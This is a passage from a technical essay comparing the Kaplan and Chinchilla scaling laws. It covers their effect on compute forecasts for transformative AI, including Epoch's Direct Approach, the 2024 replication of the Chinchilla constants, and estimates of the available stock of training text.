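The bracket is the Kaplan split's loss above the floor. Its first term comes from the limited number of parameters and shrinks quickly as compute grows. The second comes from the limited amount of text and shrinks slowly, because the Kaplan trend adds little text. At large scales the second term dominates, and M grows roughly as the square root of C. Increasing compute 100-fold on the Kaplan trend then improves performance only as much as increasing it tenfold on the best path.

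At 10¹⁹ FLOP the formula gives a gain of almost exactly 1, so the two splits are about equally good. The gain reaches 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute level that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, and 10 at about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly below GPT-3's compute. J. Tillman's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Forethought, 2026) gives similar round figures, with the two splits about equal at 10²⁰ FLOP and a gain of roughly tenfold or more at the largest scales in use.

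Tillman argues that such improvements are hard to spot in small experiments and become obvious as compute grows. This fits the history of the Kaplan scaling law. At 10²⁰ FLOP, a developer who switched from Kaplan's split of compute between model size and training data to Chinchilla's would have saved less than a fifth of the compute, which is easy to miss among the effects of other settings.

The 3.7-fold gain is one part of a larger reconstruction. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the improvements they could account for between 2012 and 2023 multiply to about 3,360:

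| Improvement | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers trained with the Kaplan split | 352 |
| From the Kaplan split to the Chinchilla split | 3.7 |
| Improvements whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6 |

On a logarithmic scale, the change of split makes up about a sixth of the total. The figure for transformers is the least certain, because it extrapolates by several orders of magnitude from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters. Raising or lowering the difference between the two networks' exponents by a quarter gives totals ranging from 485 to nearly 36,000. The factor of 3.7 for the change of split doesn't depend on those experiments.

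Tillman thinks the reconstruction leaves out part of the progress since transformers. It counts mixture-of-experts models as a flat twofold gain, but he cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰. If either is right, mixture-of-experts produced a larger gain than the Chinchilla scaling law at the same scale.

### Which Kaplan split developers used

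At PaLM's compute, the formula gives a 26-fold gain, more than six times the gain Ho and colleagues found. Both calculations compare the Kaplan law with the Chinchilla law, so a forecaster correcting an old estimate has to know why their results differ.

The explanation is the contradiction that Finnveden had to resolve in 2020. With PaLM's compute, the compute-optimal trend gives a model with 2.3 trillion parameters trained on 180 billion tokens, or 0.08 tokens per parameter. No developer trained a model like that. The Kaplan paper's other formula, minimized subject to 6ND = C as in Finnveden's extrapolation, gives 560 billion parameters and 740 billion tokens, which is very close to what Google chose. With GPT-3's compute, it gives 171 billion parameters and 307 billion tokens, and OpenAI used 175 billion and 300 billion. Ho and colleagues also note that both models were close to what the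 Kaplan laws recommend.

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that many developers' actual training recipes are unknown, so the gain they calculated is for switching between two rules and may not match what any company saved. The next table applies their method to both versions of the Kaplan split, though they calculated the gain only for the first.

| Compute under the old split (FLOP) | For comparison | Gain over the compute-optimal trend | Gain over the split Finnveden used |
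|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 2023 level in the reconstruction | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3 | 11 | 2.9 |
| 2.5 × 10²⁴ | PaLM | 26 | 3.8 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | 270 | 8.6 |
| 10³⁰ | | 11,000 | 33 |

The last column agrees well with Ho and colleagues' figures of 1.75 and 4. It is also the better guide to what developers gained, because it starts from models like the ones they built. At the scales where anyone has compared the two laws, the revision lowers the compute needed for equal performance by less than a factor of ten, except for a developer who followed the steeper trend exactly.

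The commenter who compared the graphs by eye had estimated a hundredfold saving at 10²⁷ FLOP. The two versions give savings of 380-fold and about tenfold, so Finnveden was right that the choice between them mattered.

### Extending the gain to transformative AI

Many forecasts put the compute needed for transformative AI at 10³⁰ FLOP or more, and the 11,000-fold gain in the table's last row would be a very large correction to them. A model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP under the Kaplan trend would be no better than one trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the Chinchilla law, which is less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute.

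The formula is a poor guide at 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 1.7 million times the compute used to train Chinchilla, the largest model Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their law. Under the Kaplan trend, a model at that scale would have 3 × 10¹⁶ parameters but only 5.8 trillion training tokens, or one token for every 5,000 parameters. Videau and colleagues found that the Chinchilla formula is accurate when parameters and tokens are balanced, but that its errors grow to several percent of the loss when they are most out of proportion.

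An error of that size matters because M depends on the 6.5th power of the gap between the loss and its floor. At 10³⁰ FLOP, the formula predicts a loss for the Kaplan model that is only 0.11 above the floor of 1.69. If the true loss were 3% higher, the gain would be about 13 times as large, and if it were 3% lower, the gain would shrink by an even larger factor.

The gain also depends on the Chinchilla constants. With the constants re-estimated in 2024, the gain at 10³⁰ FLOP falls from 11,000 to about 1,700 for the compute-optimal trend, and from 33 to about 4 for the split that Finnveden used. A forecaster could therefore defend almost any correction factor between 4 and 11,000 by choosing which Kaplan rule to attribute to the old estimate and which version of the Chinchilla constants to use. The forecaster can at least look up which rule the old estimate followed.

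The middle range of Finnveden's 2020 estimate was 3 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. With the original Chinchilla constants, it falls by a factor of 17 to 27, to between 2 × 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ FLOP. With the re-estimated constants, it falls by a factor of only three to four, which is no more than the uncertainty Finnveden had already allowed for in his choice of Kaplan constants.

The correction has a larger effect on how well his extrapolation matches Cotra's. Under the old split, near-maximum scores required roughly 130 to 480 trillion parameters, a range that includes Cotra's median of 300 trillion. Under the Chinchilla law, the same loss requires 1 to 3 trillion parameters with the original constants, or 10 to 31 trillion with the re-estimated ones. The benchmark scores no longer independently support a brain-sized model, because a model at least ten times smaller would score as well.

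## The Direct Approach of 2023 and its dependence on the fitted Chinchilla constants

Finnveden's benchmark extrapolation does not extend to transformative AI. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed a stricter standard that needs no benchmark. They estimated the compute needed to train a language model whose writing an expert could not tell from a person's, over a text about as long as a scientific paper. Epoch AI, where both worked, calls this the Direct Approach.

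The Direct Approach is a fixed-performance estimate of the compute needed to reach a loss just above the irreducible level. The result therefore depends on the shape of the Chinchilla formula very close to that level, where nobody has trained a model. In 2024 Barnett, Besiroglu and two colleagues found that the formula's published constants were inaccurate. Their corrected constants lower a typical Direct Approach estimate by a factor of about 200.

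### From loss to indistinguishable text

A model's loss on human text is the sum of two quantities, an identity that *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sets out:

loss = entropy of the text + KL divergence

The entropy is the loss of a perfect predictor. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. If the irreducible loss E in the Chinchilla formula equals the entropy, a model's loss above E is its KL divergence from human text.

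The divergence also determines how quickly a judge can tell the two apart. Suppose that at some point in a text, people choose each of two words half the time, while the model gives the words probabilities of 60% and 40%. The divergence is then 0.02. For a judge who knows both sets of probabilities, each such token of human text adds 0.02 on average to the logarithm of the odds that a person wrote the text.

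Barnett and Besiroglu start this ideal judge at even odds. In their main example, the judge stops on reaching 90% confidence either way, which means odds of 9 to 1, or 2.2 on the logarithmic scale. One verdict in ten will be wrong, so the average net movement towards the truth is slightly less, about 1.76. The expected number of tokens is therefore

tokens needed ≈ 1.76 / divergence

or about 86 in the two-word example. For real language, where each word depends on the ones before it, this requires an approximation. Barnett and Besiroglu treat language as a stationary ergodic process, which means that its statistical patterns don't change over time and that one long enough sample is representative of the whole.

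People are slower than the ideal judge because they miss much of the evidence. To allow for this, Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the number of tokens the ideal judge needs by a constant slowdown factor, and call the result the model's k-performance. For example, if a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves to recognise a chess program, and most games end sooner, the program should play at about grandmaster level.

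Reversing the calculation gives a target loss:

required gap above E ≈ 1.76 × slowdown factor / required text length

Both inputs came from a poll of Epoch staff. The median slowdown factor was about 53 and the median text length about 21,000 tokens, which together require a gap of 0.0044. Epoch AI estimates that an average scientific paper is about 5,600 tokens long, which requires a gap of 0.017. A gap of 0.01 corresponds to 9,300 tokens, or roughly 7,000 words.

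The last step is to find the cheapest combination of parameters and tokens that brings the Chinchilla formula's loss down to the target.

### An upper bound

The method assumes that "indistinguishability implies competence". If a model wrote worse science than people do, a good enough judge could use the flaws to recognise it. But a competent model may still be distinguishable. A Go program can play better than any person and still be easy to recognise by its style, so a model could transform science long before it could pass for a scientist. The method's compute estimate is therefore an upper bound on what a transformative model needs, provided the scaling law holds.

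In the post *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, Barnett argued that someone who thinks Chinchilla can reason coherently over the length of a tweet but not a short blog post should choose a slowdown factor between 10 and 50. Extending the corresponding curves to the length of a scientific manuscript then gives a compute requirement. Barnett used this kind of reasoning to reach a central estimate of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and a hard upper bound of about 10⁴⁰ FLOP.

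The full probability distribution was wider and extended below 10²⁵ FLOP, which developers had already reached. A commenter noticed that the first version gave a probability of about 12% that transformative AI already existed. Barnett and Besiroglu later shifted the distribution upwards because the largest training runs so far had not produced transformative AI. This lowered the probability of requirements just above 10²⁵ FLOP as well as below it.

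Epoch's interactive model, which turns the compute requirement into dates, also scales the requirement down, because an upper bound is too high to serve as a central estimate. The model takes the number of orders of magnitude by which each requirement exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP and multiplies it by 5/7, so a requirement of 10³² FLOP becomes 10³⁰ FLOP.

The model's forecasts have changed as Epoch revised the inputs. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reported a median of 2036 from the 2023 default settings, with a 70% probability of transformative AI by 2050. In 2024, Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* reported a median of 2033. Epoch's page for the model now gives 2029, with probabilities of 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Epoch says these figures come from extrapolating trends and are not its researchers' overall view.

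### Why the Kaplan law could not supply the target

A forecaster applying the Direct Approach has to know how much of a model's loss is divergence. The Chinchilla formula, E + A/N^α + B/D^β, separates divergence from the irreducible loss E, which is all that remains as N and D grow without limit. Kaplan and colleagues' curves for language were pure power laws with no such constant.

A curve like that, taken literally, implies that human text has no entropy, so a large enough model could predict every word with certainty. All of a model's loss would then count as divergence, and the ideal judge would recognise a model with a loss of 2 from a single token. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* gives the Kaplan curve as 26.4 / C^0.05. On that curve, a loss of 0.01 takes about 10⁶⁸ FLOP, 28 orders of magnitude above Barnett's hard upper bound.

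A follow-up paper by many of the same researchers later in 2020 estimated irreducible losses in several other domains, but apparently not for language. The Chinchilla law therefore gave this kind of forecast a usable target for language, which the method had lacked, as well as changing its inputs.

Leaving out the constant also distorts the rest of the fit. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six Pythia language models of different sizes with and without an irreducible loss. The scaling exponents of the two fits differed by a factor of almost two, and the fit without the constant had an average squared error nearly ten times as large.

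### The 2024 replication

Hoffmann and colleagues did not publish the losses behind their formula as a table, so for *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Josh You recovered part of the data from a chart in the original paper. Each point on the chart represented one training run. Its position showed the model's size and training compute, and its colour showed the loss. They converted the chart to a format that stores each point's coordinates and colour as text, then matched the colours against the chart's scale to read off the losses.

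This gave them 245 runs, with each loss accurate to about 0.01. They excluded five runs that used very little text for the size of the model, some with losses up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute. They then fitted the same formula to the remaining 240 by the same procedure.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Replication | Standard error in the replication |
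|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 | 125 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The printed constants fitted the recovered data badly for two reasons. The first was rounding. The unrounded constants survived as comments in the paper's source file, which give β as 0.2849 instead of the printed 0.28. Because the formula raises the number of tokens to this power, the small difference makes the data term about 13% too large for a run with 10¹¹ tokens.

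The second was a mistake in the fitting. The search adjusts the constants step by step and stops when the error has almost stopped falling. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the error over all the runs instead of adding it up. This made each improvement look smaller, so the search stopped before it reached the best fit. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed the mistake after the first version of the replication came out.

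The same mistake explains why the paper's confidence intervals were so narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent relating optimal model size to compute between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. Their own 80% confidence interval was about 50 times as wide.

With the new constants, the formula also agrees with the 2022 paper's other two methods. It gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, compared with about 70 under the published constants. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this account of the error. The recovered data are in some doubt, because a post on the Shape of Code blog, *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf*, reported mistakes in how Besiroglu and colleagues extracted them. But the agreement with the other two methods is good evidence for the new fit, because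 those methods don't use the formula.

### A worked example: a loss 0.01 above the floor

The following calculation compares the compute required under the old and new constants for a gap of 0.01, which is close to what a long scientific paper would require. Neither the Direct Approach paper nor the replication contains this calculation.

The cheapest way to reach a given gap satisfies αA/N^α = βB/D^β, as in any compute-optimal split. The parameter term therefore makes up β/(α + β) of the gap, and the data term makes up the rest. With the printed constants:

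1. The parameter term is 0.01 × 0.28/0.62 = 0.00452, and the data term is 0.01 × 0.34/0.62 = 0.00548.
2. N = (406.4/0.00452)^(1/0.34) ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
3. D = (410.7/0.00548)^(1/0.28) ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁷ tokens.
4. C = 6ND ≈ 5.7 × 10³² FLOP, or 10^32.8.

Repeating these steps with the other versions of the constants shows how much of the change comes from rounding:

| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
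|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as printed | 3.7 × 10¹⁴ | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ | 10^32.8 |
| 2022, unrounded | 3.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 10^32.5 |
| 2024 | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 10^30.5 |
| 2024, exponents rounded to 0.35 and 0.37 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 10^30.2 |
| 2024, with the five unusual runs included | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ | 10^29.3 |

The correction lowers the requirement by 2.3 orders of magnitude, or about 190-fold. Rounding accounts for less than a factor of two, and the early stop for the remaining factor of about 100. But rounding did more than the early stop to worsen the formula's fit to the data. By the replication's measure, restoring the missing digits closes 87% of the gap in fit between the printed constants and the best ones. A forecaster who checked only how well the unrounded formula matched existing models might therefore have thought the problem nearly solved.

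The two sets of constants move apart as the gap shrinks, because compute grows as the gap to the power −6.5 with the printed constants and −5.6 with the new ones. The text lengths in this table assume the median slowdown factor of 53:

| Gap above the floor | Text length (tokens) | Compute, printed 2022 constants (FLOP) | Compute, 2024 constants (FLOP) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 930 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁴ | 24-fold |
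| 0.01 | 9,300 | 5.7 × 10³² | 3.0 × 10³⁰ | 190-fold |
| 0.001 | 93,000 | 1.9 × 10³⁹ | 1.2 × 10³⁶ | 1,500-fold |

The irreducible loss does not appear in this arithmetic, but the reduction in required compute depends on measuring the target from it. The new estimate of the irreducible loss is 0.13 higher than the old one, so the same model is closer to it. Chinchilla's own gap falls from 0.25 to 0.16. If a forecaster had instead fixed the loss itself at 1.827, which is 0.01 above the new estimate, the same correction would have raised the compute requirement by a factor of more than 100,000. Under the printed constants, that loss is 0.137 above the old estimate and can be reached with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

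### The effect on Epoch's forecast

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, tested the correction on the code that Epoch had published with the Direct Approach. They ran it once with the constants of 2022 and once with those of 2024:

| | 2022 constants | 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| Median compute requirement (FLOP) | 10³⁶ | 10³⁴ |
| Median year | 2054 | 2044 |
| Probability by 2030 | 10% | 19% |
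| Probability by 2050 | 43% | 62% |
| Probability by 2100 | 83% | 89% |

Convergence Analysis rounded the compute figures to the nearest order of magnitude, so the drop of two orders of magnitude is consistent with the worked example. With the median gap from Epoch's poll, 0.0044, the same calculation gives a drop of 2.6 orders of magnitude, from 10^35.1 to 10^32.5 FLOP. Including the five unusual runs made the dates earlier still.

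Compute and algorithmic efficiency have recently grown by a combined factor of about 14 a year. At that rate, a hundredfold reduction would shift the median date by less than two years. The code gives a shift of ten years, probably because its median date is decades away, when spending can no longer outgrow the world economy and progress is much slower. The same correction would move an earlier median by less.

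Convergence Analysis warned against treating 2044 as Epoch's new forecast, because the code and the interactive model use different inputs. Epoch acknowledged in its summary of *Chinchilla Scaling* that its own upper bound relied on the old constants. The interactive model's page still lists those constants, and none of its recorded updates changes them. The page also gives A as 306, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues printed 406.4. This may be a misprint, but if the model uses 306, the requirement in the worked example falls by another factor of 2.3.

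The median of 2029 therefore comes from the old constants, but the 5/7 adjustment has a similar effect to correcting them. In the worked example, it lowers the requirement from 10^32.8 FLOP to 10^30.5, which happens to be the figure the new constants give without it. With both the new constants and the adjustment, the requirement would be 10^28.9 FLOP. The adjustment was a judgement about how far an upper bound lies above the real requirement, so the constants still need to be corrected separately.

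The same correction applies to Barnett's central range. For a 5,600-token paper and slowdown factors of 50 and 10, the printed constants give 10^31.5 to 10^36 FLOP, somewhat above the range Barnett chose. The new constants give 10^29.4 to 10^33.3. The correction lowers Barnett's estimate by about as much as Finnveden's recalculation raised Cotra's anchors, although both started from the 2022 Chinchilla paper.

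### Extrapolation far beyond the data

Even the corrected requirement in the worked example, 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, is five million times Chinchilla's training compute. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, expected most of the uncertainty to come from whether scaling laws would continue to hold. Sempere also noted how much freedom the formula allows. Besides E, it has four adjustable constants, and E can only be estimated together with them.

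Even a correct fit doesn't determine the constants uniquely. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published sets of training runs, including the data recovered from the Chinchilla paper. For each set, they fitted the formula by the usual method and then looked for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. They compared the fits' predictions at 300 times the compute of the largest run. The predicted compute needed to reach the same loss differed between equally good fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

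Some of this ambiguity arose because the usual method had not found the best constants. But two fits to an artificial dataset differed 75-fold even though both had errors within 1% of the minimum. The Direct Approach extrapolates much further than 300-fold, so the choice between equally good fits could easily matter as much as the 2024 correction did.

Epoch's model allows for some of this by treating the constants as uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for each exponent. In the worked example, raising β alone by that amount, from 0.28 to 0.33, gives 10^30.1 FLOP, and lowering it to 0.23 gives 10^36.5 FLOP. The correction was therefore within the uncertainty Epoch had already assumed. But this range is wider than the data support, because β and B have to change together for the formula to keep fitting the training runs.

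The floor is harder to establish. The standard error of E in the replication is 0.03, three times the gap in the worked example, so even if a developer trained a model of the required size, its loss would not show whether it had reached the target. More recent estimates have the same problem. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates the losses of public models given only short passages to an irreducible loss of 0.593 bits per byte. The best model measured, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. At about four bytes per token, the difference is 0.12 in the units used above, or 12 times the gap in the example.

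The estimate of the irreducible loss, E, can also vary greatly with the formula used. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted the Chinchilla formula and an alternative called Farseer to models trained on computer code. The Chinchilla formula gave a substantial irreducible loss, while Farseer's was close to zero. *Scaling Laws for Code* argues that a value near zero may be more realistic for models that read long contexts, because a long enough passage often has only one continuation in the data. If so, Chinchilla's E partly reflects the short contexts of the 2022 models, and some of the loss it counts as irreducible is divergence that a judge with more context could detect.

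A commenter on Barnett's post similarly argued that E is only the limit for one architecture, training method and dataset, and need not be the entropy of language. Barnett agreed that a limited context could keep a model from reaching the true entropy, but saw no basic problem with the idea for a sufficiently flexible class of models. His reply supports the method but not its 2023 numbers. Barnett made the same distinction, and said he used the Chinchilla constants only because they were the best available data on language models.

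Barnett and Besiroglu also answered that their approach can be tested, unlike the comparison with the brain. They proposed using it to predict how much compute a program needs to reach human level at noughts and crosses, chess and Go, then checking the predictions against the compute developers actually needed. They also described measuring the slowdown factor with an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text word by word until they are 90% sure whether a person wrote it. The games would test the general method, but they can't show whether a law fitted to language models holds over another seven orders of magnitude.

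### Whether indistinguishable text is the right target

The Chinchilla formula describes web text, but Epoch's target is scientific writing. Different kinds of text have different entropies and may have different scaling exponents. Barnett accepted this and said better data on scientific text would improve the estimate. Another commenter pointed out that developers have probably already trained on all the papers they could get. Further training on other text could then keep lowering the average loss without making a model better at science.

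An average can also hide rare but obvious errors. Sempere gave the example of image generators that draw convincing people with the wrong number of fingers. In an extreme case, a language model might choose 99% of its tokens exactly as a person would and produce gibberish for the other 1%. Its loss would be only 0.01 above the entropy, as in the worked example. The formula predicts that a person would need 9,300 tokens to recognise this model, but a reader would reach the first gibberish token after about 100.

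The calculation fails here because loss measures how well the model predicts human text, but a reader sees text the model wrote. A model can give every human sentence a reasonable probability and still sometimes write a sentence that no human would. Developers can suppress many such errors by discarding unlikely tokens, and a real model's errors are usually less blatant. But a constant slowdown factor only makes sense if people miss about the same share of the evidence for every kind of error. Sempere also doubted that the factor is constant, because judges who know they are slow could correct for it and some judges will read the evidence the wrong way.

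Several commenters questioned whether writing like a scientist shows that a model can do science. An important paper goes beyond earlier ones, so a model that matches existing papers might only be good at restating what is known. Barnett replied that the aim was to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long sequences, and that language models already write original poems. Such poems show that models can combine words in new ways, which is a weaker ability than making discoveries.

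Length is also an uncertain guide to difficulty. One commenter observed that the equations describing nature are short, although finding them means keeping many things in mind. A text length based on the finished paper could therefore be much too short. Convergence Analysis found that requiring ten times as much text moved the interactive model's median from 2033 to 2057, a bigger change than correcting the constants produced in Epoch's code.

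Science also requires observation. A model could invent plausible measurements, and a judge who only read the paper could not tell. Barnett and Besiroglu's definition allows a judge with unlimited time and any tools, who could presumably repeat the experiment, but the slowdown factor in their estimate describes an ordinary expert reading text. Barnett conceded that science takes more than good thinking, and called it questionable to assume that models that think well would lead to transformative AI.

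These objections concern the claim that the estimate is an upper bound. Barnett and Besiroglu say the real requirement is lower if a transformative model needs less than the ability to pass for a scientist. But it could be higher if a model could pass for a scientist over 9,300 tokens and still be unable to do research. Sempere called the result a conditional forecast of an upper bound, and one condition is that the judge and the text are demanding enough to reveal a model that can't do research.

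## Training data required under each law, compared with the data available

The corrected Direct Approach example requires 2.5 × 10¹⁵ tokens of text as well as 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Developers can buy more chips, but that much text may not exist. Under the Kaplan law, the need for data grows so slowly with compute that forecasters had little reason to worry about a shortage. Under the Chinchilla law, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP needs about six times as much text as the public web is thought to supply.

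### Tokens required at each level of compute

Kaplan and colleagues start their compute-optimal rule at 20 billion tokens for one petaflop/s-day. This is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The rule is

D = 2 × 10¹⁰ × (C / (8.64 × 10¹⁹))^0.27

The starting point for the Chinchilla law is 20 tokens per parameter. Together with C = 6ND, that gives

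D = √(20C / 6)

| Compute (FLOP) | Kaplan law: tokens | Chinchilla law: tokens | Ratio | Orders of magnitude beyond the Kaplan runs | Orders of magnitude beyond the Chinchilla runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 0.87 trillion | 18 trillion | 21 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| 10³⁰ | 10 trillion | 1,800 trillion | 175 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| 10³⁵ | 230 trillion | 580,000 trillion | 2,500 | 13.9 | 13.5 |

The last two columns measure the distance from the largest experiments behind each law. The largest model behind the 2020 law would have used about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in a full-length run, and Hoffmann and colleagues stopped their fixed-budget experiments at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Counting Chinchilla itself as a test of the 2022 law reduces the values in the last column by 2.3 orders of magnitude.

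Other versions of the Kaplan constants give between 5.8 and 17 trillion tokens at 10³⁰ FLOP, a small difference compared with the 1,800 trillion required under the Chinchilla law. The Kaplan paper's overfitting rule changes the estimate much more. Under that rule, the dataset of a compute-optimal model grows as C^0.54, slightly faster than under the Chinchilla law, and reaches about 7,600 trillion tokens at 10³⁰ FLOP.

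### Estimates of the stock of text

The first counts of available text after the Chinchilla paper came to only a few trillion tokens. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on MassiveText, which held about 2.35 trillion tokens, an estimate based on each source's share of the training data and the number of passes through it. Training went through the Wikipedia portion 3.4 times. In the post *chinchilla's wild implications* (2022), nostalgebraist counted about 3.2 trillion tokens of available text. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a 160-billion-parameter model using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times GPT-3's compute.

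Epoch AI's first estimate, also from 2022, was about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. In a heavily revised version of that work, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, started from the size of Google's index instead:

1. The index holds about 250 billion pages, though the true number could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.
2. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. The indexed web therefore holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which allows for the uncertainty in each input, has a median of 510 trillion.
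3. Between 10% and 40% of web text, after duplicates are gone, is good enough to train on.
4. Training on the same text several times is worth up to three to five times as much text.

The last two steps nearly cancel each other out. In their summary of the revision, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This estimate remains Epoch's latest for public text.

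| Estimate | Tokens | What it counts | Largest compute-optimal run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nostalgebraist, 2022 | 3.2 trillion | Available text | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 10 trillion | High-quality text, about half of it from the web | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 300 trillion | Filtered public text, with repetition | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| Epoch AI, projection for 2030 | 400 to 20,000 trillion | Text, images, video and audio, with repetition | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |

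Much of the hundredfold increase in Epoch's estimate over two years came from changed assumptions rather than growth of the web. In 2022, Epoch assumed that developers would need about as much curated text, such as books and scientific papers, as web text. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could do better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Allowing for training on the same text more than once raised it by a further factor of two to five.

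Under the Kaplan law, the stock of 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a run of more than 10³⁵ FLOP, so the supply of text would not have limited any forecast with a central estimate below that level. Under the Chinchilla law, Cotra's median model needs 6.4 × 10¹⁵ data points, which is 21 times the stock even if each data point is a single token, and the Direct Approach example needs eight times the stock. Finnveden's benchmark extrapolation, corrected with the 2024 constants, needs 140 to 410 trillion tokens, which is about what the web can supply.

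Developers may use up the text well before they reach 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because they train on more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal. At five times the Chinchilla ratio, a training run of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would use all 300 trillion tokens. At a hundred times the ratio, a run of 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use them all, and that is about half of Epoch's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. Epoch's median date for using the whole stock was 2028, or 2025 in its scenario with the hundredfold ratio. A developer who runs short can return to the compute-optimal ratio.

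### What repeated text is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained models on the same text several times and fitted a law for what the repeats were worth. The law replaces the number of training tokens with an effective number, the amount of new text that would have produced an equally good model in one pass. This number levels off exponentially:

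D′ = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose value. Villalobos and colleagues interpret the results to mean that repetition can make a text worth at most 3 to 15 times as much as a single pass. Four passes are worth 2.6 times as much as one at the low end of that range and 3.7 times at the high end, while forty passes are worth 3 times and 14 times as much. The first few repeats are therefore nearly as good as new text at the high end, and later ones add little at either end.

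Muennighoff and colleagues also found that repeating text or adding computer code could make up for losing as much as 75% of the text. But Epoch's figure of 300 trillion tokens already includes the benefit of repetition, so a forecaster cannot multiply it by four.

### A scaling law for scarce data

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to runs that used less than one full pass through the data, so it uses one variable for both the amount of text a model has seen and the amount that exists. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) identifies two further failures. The formula predicts that loss rises without limit as the data shrinks to nothing, but a model that has learned nothing can still achieve a finite loss by giving every token the same probability. The formula also predicts that adding parameters always lowers the loss, but a large enough model will overfit a small dataset.

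Their replacement separates D, the number of unique tokens, from T, the number of tokens processed with repeats:

L(N, D, T) = E + (L₀ − E) × h / (1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it is the natural logarithm of 32,000, or 10.37. The first two terms of h correspond to the Chinchilla formula's penalties for too few parameters and too little training. The third penalizes overfitting and grows with model size but shrinks with the amount of unique data. The formula reduces to the Chinchilla one when h is small and unique data is plentiful. As h grows, the loss levels off at L₀.

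Bryant and Liu tested the formula on four sets of their own experiments, covering images, fluid flow and children's stories, and on five published sets of language-model runs. Each time they fitted it to most of the runs and predicted the rest, which had either the most compute or the most data. It had the lowest error in 16 of 18 such tests. These are typical errors when predicting the runs with the most compute:

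| Training runs | Chinchilla formula | Muennighoff formula | Bryant and Liu's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla paper, no repetition | 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, repeated text | 9.3% | 8.3% | 6.0% |
| Children's stories, repeated text | 16.7% | 7.9% | 18.3% |

The last row is one of the two failures, which is awkward because it is the only one of their own experiments with language models. The four experiments together used 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. The results are good evidence that a data-limited law needs an overfitting term, but they do not show how large that term should be for a model that uses trillions of times more compute.

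The overfitting term matters for forecasts because it implies that every dataset has a best model size. Beyond that size, adding parameters raises the lowest achievable loss, however much compute is available. Bryant and Liu also use the formula to divide a budget between data and compute. In an illustration with overfitting constants they chose, at web prices for data the model makes about three passes through the text, with no visible rise in loss. If data is a thousand times more expensive, a much smaller model makes 1,250 passes, and the loss rises from 2.14 to 2.66.

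### Training a larger model on less text

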